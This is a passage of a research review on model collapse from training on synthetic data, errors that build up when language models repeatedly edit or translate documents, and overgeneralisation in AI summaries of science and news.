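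For rare facts and minority views, definition 7 matters most, and the regression example is a poor test of it. Each generation adds fresh noise with the original variance, so the spread of the data can't shrink as it does when a model has to estimate the spread from samples. The "no" in that row is therefore very weak evidence about a language model's tail. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had yet worked out how replacing or accumulating data affects the kinds of collapse that an average error doesn't measure.

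They expect that when synthetic text accumulates beside human text, average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, but models will lose part of the tail of the distribution. They say it is unclear how much will be lost and how quickly. This concession is more telling because Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also wrote the accumulation paper and so are parties to the dispute.

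### Where keeping the data is not enough

Dohmatob and colleagues found that, in a regression setting, a model can stop improving as its training set grows even when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. They call this *strong model collapse*, and it falls under definition 5.

Suppose, as a simpler case, that 99% of our measurements centre on the true value, 100, and the other 1% come from a faulty instrument and centre on 110. More measurements reduce the random error, but the average settles at 100.1 and won't reach 100 while the mixture stays the same. The remaining error can be small, as it is here. The theorem's importance for a real model depends on the size of that error, which grows with the share of synthetic data and with how wrong they are.

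This is compatible with the π²/6 bound. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error stays bounded when each generation adds a batch of the same size, while Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it does not fall to zero when the data grow but the synthetic share stays fixed. This floor on the error also depends on the training procedure. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data produces the floor, whereas a simple two-stage procedure lets the excess error fall to zero.

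Accumulation can also fail outright. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that gives the observed data the highest probability, much as language model training does. They found conditions under which accumulation works even as the synthetic share approaches 100%. They also constructed cases in which the method learns correctly from real data but collapses rapidly when repeatedly retrained with its own output, even though the real data stay in the training set.

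In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in a simple statistical model of language that training on a mix of human and synthetic data stays close to the original distribution only if developers limit the synthetic part. Developers also can't keep training on all the accumulated text indefinitely. If each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it instead, the number of human documents in that sample falls as the amount of synthetic text grows. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test error appears to stabilise in this setting too, but they knew of no proof.

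### Fresh human text

People also keep writing new text, and *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) works out what these new human data do when the learner can't tell them from synthetic data. In its simplest problem, the learner estimates an average, updating the estimate in each of many rounds by averaging all the observations received so far. A share s of each round's new observations comes from a model built on the previous estimate.

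If s is less than one half, the expected squared error after t rounds falls roughly as 1/t, the same rate as with purely human data. If s is more than one half, it falls roughly as

1 / t^(2(1 − s))

which can be very slow. With a synthetic share of 90%, halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for human data alone. At 100% the error stops falling and the π²/6 plateau returns.

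Synthetic data can do more harm when the task is sorting things into two classes. In one of the simplest such problems, finding the cut-off point on a line, a learner that always picks the cut-off with the fewest mistakes on the pooled data can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Amin and colleagues also give algorithms whose error goes to zero at any share of synthetic labels, given unlimited computing time. The stall is therefore partly due to the standard way of learning from the pooled data.

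Fresh data also dilute old errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analysed diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a fraction f of each generation's data is fresh and each generation's own error is small, an error from m generations ago has a weight of (1 − f)^(2m). After three generations, an error keeps under 2% of its weight if half the data are fresh, and 53% if a tenth are.

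Dilution protects some features better than others. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, considers an image generator that learns perfectly but stops slightly before removing all the noise, as such programs normally do for numerical reasons. The loop then settles into a fixed state that differs from the original data, with much more damage to fine structure than to coarse structure. The loss of glasses in the face experiment was similar, although that involved a different kind of model.

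### Models that train on one another's output

The web contains the output of many models, so a developer's next crawl will include text from competitors' models. Vu and colleagues simulated this with two small language models. One started with science questions, the other with school mathematics problems, and both had the same collection of books. In each generation, each model responded to prompts from its own subject, and both trained on the combined responses and the initial data.

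The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 after 15 generations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Similarity measures how alike the two models' answers are, with 1 as the maximum.

| Measure | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model's loss on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
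| Science model's loss on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model's loss on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on maths | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on the shared books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model became much more accurate on the other's subject and lost almost no accuracy on its own. Each had effectively learned from the other's private data without seeing it. Their answers on both subjects also became more alike. On the shared books, the models converged even without synthetic text, and adding it made them only slightly more similar. Some of the resemblance between commercial models may likewise come from common human sources.

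Vu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on only 12,500 texts per generation, and all the new data were synthetic. A real web crawl would also collect new human writing, and a competitor's output would rarely be such a clean sample of a subject the developer's own model hadn't learned.

In this experiment every model learned from every other. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, instead allow any network of connections between models and prove which models collapse. A stable source is one that never changes, such as a supply of human data or a frozen model. A model that keeps training collapses if no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models. It also collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from another model that keeps training without a stable source.

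If three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on 99% human text and 1% output from one of the three, all four collapse. The three have no human text to correct their error, so it grows without limit, and so does the 1% share that reaches the fourth. Results for single models had suggested that plenty of human data would protect the fourth.

Small changes to the network can have the same effect. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a frozen model anchors four others, and none of them collapses. Once the frozen model starts learning from one of the four, all five collapse, including one that also receives human data.

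These theorems apply as the number of training rounds goes to infinity, and they define collapse as error that grows without bound relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Over the few generations that a developer might run, a 1% share of a slowly growing error could be too small to notice. In practice, the theorems give a developer who buys or collects synthetic text reason to ask what the model that generated it was trained on.

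### Selecting and checking synthetic text

So far the loops have mostly passed on whatever the models produced. A check can bring in information from outside the loop, for instance by running generated code or comparing an answer with a known solution. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a checker passes 95% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, fewer than 3% of the answers that pass are wrong. The next model can then learn from better material than the last one produced.

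A filter that favours typical writing can reduce the share of rare subjects each time it is applied. Suppose that one text in ten concerns a rare subject, and that the filter passes 95% of the common texts and half of the rare ones. Rare texts then make up 5.5% of what remains. If each new model reproduces the share it learned and its output goes through the same filter, rare texts make up less than 0.5% after five rounds of filtering in total.

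A biased filter is worse than the random losses from sampling because it lowers the expected share of rare texts every time, however large the sample. Keeping human data limits the damage. If unfiltered human text makes up half of every training set in this example, the rare share levels off at just under 7%.

Zhang and Chen (2026) cite a finding by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. Their own paper, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, is about the selection of variables. They used a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements. One program selected the genes that looked relevant, and another then fitted a model to them. When an earlier model supplied the values to predict, the genes selected by the first program drifted away from those it had selected using real values. Refitting with real values did not correct this,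 because the second program could use only the genes that the first had kept.

Accumulation helps there only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, adding more data only reinforces the wrong choice. A quality filter for web pages could fail in a similar way if it were trained on model output as examples of good writing, because a developer can't train on pages that the filter has already removed.

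Developers can also give some texts more weight than others in training. Amin and colleagues show that when the synthetic share is high enough, giving extra weight to the first round of data, which is entirely human, works better than weighting all data equally. This requires a record of which data came first. Xie and Hu list a related measure, watermarks that let developers recognise and filter out synthetic data.

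Some proposed remedies have weaker guarantees than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues suggested editing parts of the existing data instead of generating whole new datasets, and proved that this prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof assumes the number of edits shrinks by a fixed proportion every generation, so the models train mostly on real data. In Zhu and colleagues' own test with GPT-2, however, the share of edited material declined only slightly.

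### What large training runs can show

Some developers train on synthetic text on purpose, as the makers of the Phi models did with machine-written "textbooks". They can choose the subjects, reject bad output and decide how much to include. When a web crawl contains unlabelled AI text, developers can control these things only through imperfect filtering, and they may not know how much of it there is. The success of deliberately chosen synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that contamination is harmless.

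In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, textbook-style synthetic text often did harm even when most of the mixture was natural text, and the harm was greatest when the total amount of training data was small. Mixtures with rephrased documents did no harm in that study, but they were tested for only one round of training, so this result may not hold after several.

None of the experiments described here shows whether AI-written web pages have already made a deployed model worse. A more direct test would be to train the same model from scratch on web crawls from different years, using equal amounts of text and the same filters, and then measure its knowledge of rare facts separately from its average performance. The web changes in other ways from year to year, so the experimenters would also need a version of each crawl with as much AI-written text removed as possible.

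Comparing released models is much less informative. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, newer models stored far more rare facts than older ones, so any harm from contamination was evidently smaller than the combined benefit of other improvements. Contamination could still have kept the newer models from learning some rare facts. Outsiders have little means of checking because, as Vu and colleagues note, developers have generally left details of their training data out of their reports since 2023.

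## Documents rewritten many times by language models

Retraining on generated text changes the model, whereas repeated editing changes only the document, with each edit starting from the previous version. Summaries are expected to leave things out, but in most of the experiments below, the instructions required the model to preserve the content, so anything missing or altered at the end is an error.

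### Edits that should cancel out

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such errors with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they released in April 2026. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music in text form. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't require.

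Testers normally judge an edit by comparing it with a correct version, which an expert has to write. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one environment, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If an edit would destroy information, such as the order of a document's sections, the instructions require the model to record it in a separate file so that the inverse edit can restore it.

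An edit followed by its inverse is one round trip, which counts as two interactions. The main test ran ten round trips, each starting from the result of the last.

For every domain, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content of the returned document and scores how well it matches the original, from 0 to 100. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients does not affect it. Because of the weights, a score of 80 only loosely means that a fifth of the content is wrong.

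A model could also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps, and it classified 93.8% as at least partial attempts at the task. In about one step in six, the model did only part of the edit. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' performance.

### Scores after 2 and 20 interactions

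All 19 models lost content. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| GPT 5 (OpenAI) | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Large 3 (Mistral) | 82.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o (OpenAI) | 45.6 | 14.7 |

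On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of their score, and all 19 models lost about half. A short test would have ranked some models wrongly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but finished 16 points apart.

These scores are for models available by April 2026, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI's score rose by 57 points in the 16 months between the tested version of GPT 4o (November 2024) and GPT 5.4 (March 2026).

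Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain in which most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. The researchers connect Python's results with training, since developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right. Format may also matter. GPT 5.2 preserved repetitive, heavily structured files slightly better than natural prose, which suggests that articles and reports may be somewhat more vulnerable.

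### A few severe errors

The average score falls smoothly, but a single document's score usually doesn't. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip. Such failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By the end of the test, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's had included at least one.

The slow decline therefore comes partly from averaging over hundreds of documents. The owner of one ledger would typically see several nearly perfect edits and then one that ruins a section. An owner who had found the early edits reliable might well have stopped checking by then. The stronger models did better mainly because their critical failures came later and less often.

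The errors of the best models are also harder to see. Missing content made up 70–73% of the loss with GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the weakest models in the test, but only 22–27% with the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. A file with forty wrong amounts has the same length and layout as before, whereas one missing forty entries is visibly shorter.

### Tools, document length and irrelevant files

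In the main test, the models had to write out the whole edited document. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, final scores fell by about 6 points on average, even though a model with tools could change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models often used the tools to write files out by hand anyway, and the tool calls gave them two to five times as much text to read.

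This result provides little evidence about simple jobs because the benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Code would help most with these tasks.

Longer documents degraded more, and the difference grew with every edit. In a separate experiment with five types of document and no irrelevant files, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after one round trip on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9.

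Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten, so a test of one round trip would have understated their effect.

### Why the damage slows

After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 had both preserved much more than they would have if every trip had kept the same fraction as the first. If each trip keeps a fraction r of what is left, n trips leave rⁿ. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one trip, so ten would leave 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3%, which would leave about 56%.

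| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro, forecast | Gemini 3.1 Pro, observed | GPT 5.4, forecast | GPT 5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 62.5 | 73.1 |
| 10 | 72.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 | 71.5 |

Gemini stays close to the forecast for the first five or six round trips and then almost stops losing content, probably because of the test's design. Most environments had fewer than ten editing tasks, and some had only five, so from the sixth round trip onward the models increasingly repeated edits they had already done.

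Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in one environment from each of 50 domains. GPT 5.4's final score was 87.1 when it repeated the same edit and its inverse ten times, but 66.9 when the edits varied. The two conditions had scored the same after the first round trip. A model seems to do most of the damage a given edit can do on the first attempt, then settle into a stable, slightly wrong cycle. Laban and colleagues suspect that the main results would have been worse if every environment had used ten different edits.

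Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT 5.4 was already nearly 5 points above its forecast after five round trips, before any edit had been repeated. Differences between documents probably account for much of this. If half of the documents survived every edit perfectly and the other half lost 11.4% of their remaining score each time, the average after one round trip would be 94.3, the same as for GPT 5.4. After ten it would be about 65 instead of the forecast 56, because the first half would stay at 100 while the second lost fewer points each time. The Python results show that real documents do differ this much.

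In that example, the fragile documents end at about 30. The constant-rate forecast overestimates the average damage across all documents and greatly underestimates the damage to the fragile ones.

When the test was extended to 100 interactions by repeating the available edits, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. The loss slowed to about half a percent per round trip, roughly a tenth of the initial rate, but showed no sign of stopping.

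### Translation there and back

The experiments in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* used ordinary prose and much smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translated short passages from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles out of English and back 100 times. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked each claim in every new version against the original passage. The resulting score penalises false claims but not omissions, so a passage could lose detail without its score falling.

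In one news item, the figure 50,000 stayed the same through repeated translation while nearly everything it referred to changed. The original was about a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and the story included an explosion.

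Thai was the most damaging of the six languages. On the news articles, factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. Results for German and Dutch were similar to those for French. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen much less Thai in training, but Thai also differs more from English in script and grammar, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

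Adding a second model to the chain didn't reliably help or hurt. When Llama and Mistral shared the French translations, the result was slightly worse than with either model alone. For Thai, the pair did better than Mistral and worse than Llama. The worst route passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English. After ten circuits, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the rewritten text. Ninety more circuits reduced that to 4%, so here too most of the damage came early.

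Lowering the sampling temperature was one of two simple changes that reduced the loss in tests with Llama on 30 news articles. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy after repeated translation into French and back dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling for the whole chain. A model at near-zero temperature almost always gives the same output for the same input, so once a passage comes back from French unchanged, later rounds will probably leave it unchanged too. That would explain why accuracy stopped falling, and it resembles the stable cycle in DELEGATE-52.

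The other change was a stricter prompt. The standard prompt already told the model to preserve all the original meaning in its translation. Translations preserved more when a longer prompt also told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, and less when the prompt only requested a translation. People who translate a web page rarely write such instructions, and many chat services don't let them set the temperature.

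The models also rephrased English articles without translating them. The wording changed quickly and accuracy declined more steadily, with no clear end to the decline after 100 rounds. None of these models had more than nine billion parameters, so current systems probably don't lose accuracy at the same rate. DELEGATE-52 is better evidence that much stronger models have the same problem.

### Drift towards attractors

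Errors in a chain can be systematic. If a model has a slight bias toward a certain tone or length, each rewrite pushes the text a little further in that direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) looked for such biases with a *transmission chain*, an experiment in which each participant receives the previous one's version of a text and passes on its own.

The experiment started with 20 human-written texts and ran chains of 50 steps with six models, repeating each chain five times. Each chain's instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

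An *attractor* is a value that texts approach from different starting points. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final = a + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, each repetition of the chain brings the property closer to a/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with a = 6 and s = 0.4. The attractor is then at 10 years. A text that needs 20 years of schooling would need 14 after one chain and 11.6 after two, while a text that needs 5 would rise to 8 and then to 9.2.

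Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, so the attractors' strength is more informative than their existence. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a level close to zero, which is probably what developers want. The direction of other changes depended on the model. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. A text's difficulty could barely change in a single pass and still shift dramatically over a whole chain.

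A straight line is a crude summary in some cases. With the Llama3 models, positivity split into two clusters as texts became either very cheerful or very gloomy, and a single attractor can't describe that pattern.

Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. This is mildly reassuring for documents whose content is supposed to survive, because the instruction to preserve meaning limits the attraction. Raising the temperature, however, strengthened attraction during rephrasing. The study didn't check facts, so it doesn't show whether rephrased texts that kept their tone also kept their dates and names.

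As in DELEGATE-52, results after one step poorly predicted results after many. In the chains where models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced transmission chains in 1932 to study how people change a story as they retell it. Perez and colleagues borrowed the method and the idea of attractors from this line of research, but they ran no human chains, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* uses the children's game only as an analogy. We can't tell from either study whether models distort a text more than people would.

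The theory of human chains predicts something similar. As *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises it, when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the material drifts towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. Perez and colleagues are wary of assuming that language models have expectations in the human sense, and their line-fitting method doesn't require that assumption. They also cite earlier chains of models, some of which reproduced human biases, such as a preference for gender stereotypes and for information about threats, while others favoured factual statements in a way that people don't. Human chains can also improve what they pass on, and psychologists have reproduced such gains in the laboratory.

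### Originals and version histories

In all of these experiments, the model worked from only the latest version. In an office, somebody usually has the original, and the software may keep every version since. If people went back to the original each time, most of the accumulated damage would disappear. For example, ten translations made separately from one English text each contain the errors of only one translation.

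Successive edits to a working document have to build on one another, so the saved original helps only if someone compares it with the latest version. That is hard after a model has split, sorted and merged a file, because an ordinary comparison program marks moved lines as well as wrong ones. Giving the comparison to another model doesn't easily solve the problem. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched their originals, and among documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores.

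Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, tested Git, the version-control system most programmers use, on documents that AI agents were editing. Git keeps a full history and can merge changes that two people make at the same time. The researchers planted faults in the agents' edits. Git merged the changes without reporting a conflict in 176 of 180 trials, and 123 planted faults ended up in the final documents.

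Git handled every trial in which the only difficulty was two sets of simultaneous changes. It had no information about which changes the user had asked for, so it treated a deleted citation like any other edit. The experimenters inserted the 123 faults themselves, so the count doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes. The faults do show that an error can enter a complete version history without triggering a warning. Without a warning, nobody would have a reason to open the old version, even though it would still be there.

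Chen and colleagues propose a stricter check. Before an agent edits anything, their system records which files the agent may change, how many lines it may change, and which passages must stay word for word. The system then blocks any edit that breaks these limits. In a larger comparison with three models, no planted fault got past this check, and the agents still completed 84–89% of the tasks. When agents had to replace whole files safely, they completed under 5%. The check protects exact wording in small, local edits, but it can't verify that a rewritten paragraph is still true.

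Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the team's DELEGATE-52 benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, and Chen and colleagues' results support it for one kind of document. The post gives no measurements of such systems, so the size of the improvement across the other domains is unknown.

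Version histories also stay with the document's owner. Someone who finds the tenth rewrite on a website has no earlier version to compare it with, and the quality of the writing may be misleading. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) argues that when AI agents relay information over several steps, accurate copying matters more than good writing, but human readers can judge only the writing. In *Lost Before Translation*, readers found texts that had gone through 100 rounds of AI rewriting more polished and credible than the originals, although the rewritten texts conveyed fewer correct facts and a narrower range of views.

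## News and research summarised by language models

A summary has to leave something out. If language models tended to omit the same kinds of detail, such as who took part in a study, how long it lasted and how sure the researchers were, their summaries of many different papers would all overstate the findings. Random omissions would be less harmful because they would make summaries less complete without slanting them.

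### Conclusions broader than the original

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this bias in ten models. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The full articles all reported clinical studies.

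Two coders classed a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they contained at least one of three features:

- a *generic*, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, as in "the drug lowers blood pressure" where the study found that it lowered blood pressure in a particular group
- a recommendation, where the original only described a result.

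A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had a generalised conclusion and the original did not. The coders compared each summary only with its source, so the study doesn't show whether the broader claims were false.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

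Other cases were much milder. In a summary about weight-loss surgery and cancer, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the patient group and the comparison with patients who had no surgery. The coders still counted this as an overgeneralisation, so the rates overstate how often a summary would seriously mislead a reader.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 did.

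| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and that Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The second conclusion is open to doubt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list as overgeneralising. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 is also above the significance threshold of 0.025 set in their methods.

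Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. A simpler possibility is that the instruction produced longer summaries, which had more room for a broad claim, and a single such claim was enough to class a whole text as generalized.

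For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. With that odds ratio, if 20% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would. The comparison included no Claude model. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might have done worse than the digest's experts.

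Some papers state their main result more strongly in the abstract than in the discussion, so even an accurate summary of the abstract would overstate the paper's findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections.

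Abstracts may also be getting less cautious as researchers use AI to write them. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the drop, but so could other changes in a fast-growing field.

### Certainty in newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study with 2026 models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation for their result, which is that language models treat generic claims as more credible than they should.

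The closest test of newer models is *From 'May' to 'Is'*, which measured how certain a text sounds rather than how widely its claims apply. The researchers asked models to rewrite single-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. By the same test, journalists' news reports on the same findings changed it in 24% of cases, though the comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims.

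Gemini raised the certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%, whereas GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. When five smaller models worked on whole abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. However, the researchers had not checked their scoring of whole documents against human judgments.

Instructions helped more here than in the earlier study. Prompting the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the prompt removed most of the bias but left many individual errors.

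The two studies have conflicting results on temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, setting the temperature to 0 increased the distortion for every model. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a user who wants a cautious summary can't rely on temperature alone.

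### AI assistants and the news

More people now get news through language models. The share of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey who used chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of people in a nine-country survey had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news.

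The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants' answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and each broadcaster added a request to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers.

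| Type of problem | What it includes | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|---|
| Any | | 45% |
| Sourcing | Missing sources, or sources that don't support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy | Wrong or outdated facts, wrong quotes | 20% |
| Context | Too little background for a non-expert | 14% |
| Direct quotes | Invented, altered or misattributed words | 12% of answers that contained quotes |

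The journalists also checked whether answers presented opinion as fact or added a slant that the source lacked. Both problems were less common than missing context.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers.

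Some errors are paraphrases presented as direct quotations. A British union leader had said that refuse workers couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", and Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". In another answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*. A reader would have had to go through both Gemini's answer and the Wikipedia page to find the original report, which was behind a paywall.

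These rates don't measure summarising alone, because an assistant also has to find and choose its sources, and a fair summary of an outdated article can give a wrong answer. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants use their journalism. The study had no human-written answers, so it can't show how much worse the assistants were than a journalist answering the same questions.

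The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, since the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The earlier round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

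The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television), but other groups have tested newer models. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on BBC stories published the same day. The best scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions, but scored 11–13% lower when they had to answer in their own words, as they do for ordinary users.

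Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI with less favourable results, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained a factual error. These tests used questions and standards that were too different to show whether assistants improved after 2025.

### More varied articles with fewer names

Newsrooms routinely rewrite one another's stories, and a language model can do this quickly and cheaply. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, found that whether such rewriting makes news sound more alike depends on what the news was like before.

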